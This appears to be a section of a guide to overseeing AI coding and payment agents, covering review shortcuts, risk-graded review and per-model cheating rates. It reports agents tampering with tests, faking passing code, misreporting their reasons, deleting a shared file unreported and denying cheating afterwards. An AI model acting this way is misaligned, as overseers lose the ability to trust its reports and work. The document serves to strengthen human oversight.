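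Some developers checked the agent's plan closely and then assumed the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." This approach fails when the agent departs from the plan, and another developer had seen agents start "doing random things" after half an hour or an hour. It also fails when the plan is right but a detail is wrong, for example when the plan is to update an account and then pay it, but the account belongs to a thief.

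*Trusting passed tests.* Reading test results is much faster than reading code, but code can pass its tests and still not work. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests.

Developers skimmed the names of functions, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked it to draw. A summary is little help when it misdescribes the agent's work. One developer estimated that agents gave the wrong reason for their actions about 10% of the time, but still sounded confident.

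*Deferring to the agent on unfamiliar work.* One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Automation bias is understandable here, because the reviewer knew too little Go to judge the code independently. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed, which doesn't help when both make the same mistake.

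Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can fully inspect everything an agent does. That seems right when the stakes are low. One developer let an agent "run wild" on demonstration software, while another read and approved every line that went into a larger system. The shortcuts become dangerous when people carry them over from low-stakes work to high-stakes work. The interviews can't show how often this happens or how many faults each shortcut lets through. They also took place when agents did smaller tasks than they do now, and the researchers expect longer tasks to need more oversight.

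### Reviewing code that AI has written

The volume of AI output puts pressure on human review most clearly in coding. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Code is easier to oversee than payments because developers can usually restore an earlier version, and automated tests can check a change before release.

*Line-by-line review* gives reviewers the best chance of understanding what they approve, but it takes longer with every line the agents write. Kang, who works at the cloud consultancy DoiT International, cites research that found review times were 91% longer with AI coding tools. The same paper reports that the software company Atlassian found the cost of human feedback seriously limited the value of its coding agents.

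*Review graded by risk* concentrates reviewers' time where a fault would do most harm. Kang's scheme for banks grades a change by whether it affects a function for which the regulator requires human oversight, how close it is to customers, whether the bank can reverse it, and whether it involves personal data. For a change to the credit approval threshold, a person approves the approach before the agent writes any code, then approves the release. For a new screen in the banking app, the agent writes and tests the code and a person approves only the release. A new field in an internal log goes live automatically, with monitoring.

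Suppose five developers each have two hours a day for review, or 600 minutes in total, and their agents produce 60 changes. At 30 minutes each, a full review would take 1,800 minutes. With assumed times for each kind of change, the graded version fits:

| Kind of change | Changes per day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decisions | 6 | 45 | 270 |
| Customer app | 18 | 15 | 270 |
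| Internal tools | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 60 | | 540 |

Kang's rules can grade a change too low, though. They normally send a purely internal change to the automated level, even if it is irreversible and touches personal data. A script that permanently deletes old staff files could therefore run without anyone reading it. Grading by the strictest answer, as in the housing office's table, avoids this.

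The conditions for moving a type of change to a lighter level of review, which include 20 clean releases in a row and a rejection rate below 5%, are also too easy to meet. Twenty clean releases give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of releases are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything would also have a rejection rate below 5%, as Claude Code's users do. Kang proposes tracking how long reviews take, which would expose some approvals given without proper checking, and requires approval from compliance staff. The paper's estimate that graded review keeps 84–97% of the agents' speed comes from a model, and no bank has yet shown it in practice.

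*Automated tests with human review of selected changes* save the most time. Some of Anthropic's customers have partly adopted this approach, letting agents work without approval at each step and having engineers review the result. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers receive the finished changes. At Nuro, research agents work overnight and hand over their changes in the morning. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automated approval for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code, he checks the review before it goes out.

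Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This figure measures output, and the keenest developers may have switched first. For the Adobe and Nuro projects, Anthropic doesn't say how many faulty changes the engineers missed.

The tests themselves need protection. Agents sometimes write code that produces the expected test answers without doing the task, or they tamper with the tests, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting such cheating. Tests hidden from the agent added very little, while a second AI model that judged the code was highly effective in clear cases. A person still needs to review doubtful cases.

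A company with more code than its developers can read should probably combine these methods. It can test every change, store the tests where the agent can't edit them, have a second model look for cheating, and save line-by-line reading for code that handles money, personal data or access rights. Its developers can also read a random sample of the remaining changes to check whether the grading works.

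### Why the choice of model matters

How much checking an agent needs depends heavily on the model behind it. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

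The rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%. The last column shows how much harm a case of cheating must do, on average, for checking to pay for itself if it costs £4 per finished task and catches 60% of the cheating.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | about £830 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | about £160 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | about £83 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | about £13 |
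| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | about £11 |

At these rates, an office using Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to check almost everything, while one using Astra could check only costly tasks. The maker's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since the rates for Google's best and worst models differ by a factor of nearly eight. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, so an update can change how much review an office needs.

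The absolute figures may not apply to office work, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating, and an ordinary invoice offers fewer chances to cheat. The rates also leave out honest mistakes. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences mean little, but uncertainty of that size could not explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

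Models also differ widely in other tests, though the rates vary from test to test. In tests of hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because the AI that checked for cheating may have missed some. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. It cautions that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. An office should therefore compare models only within the same test, then try its chosen model on its own tasks, using invented invoices and a payment system that moves no money.

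When the institute questioned models afterwards, they often failed to admit cheating. The housing office should therefore take its list of payments from the bank, not from the agent's report. Even Astra cheated in about one run in 125, so whichever model the office uses, an officer should still ring the supplier before a new account number takes effect.
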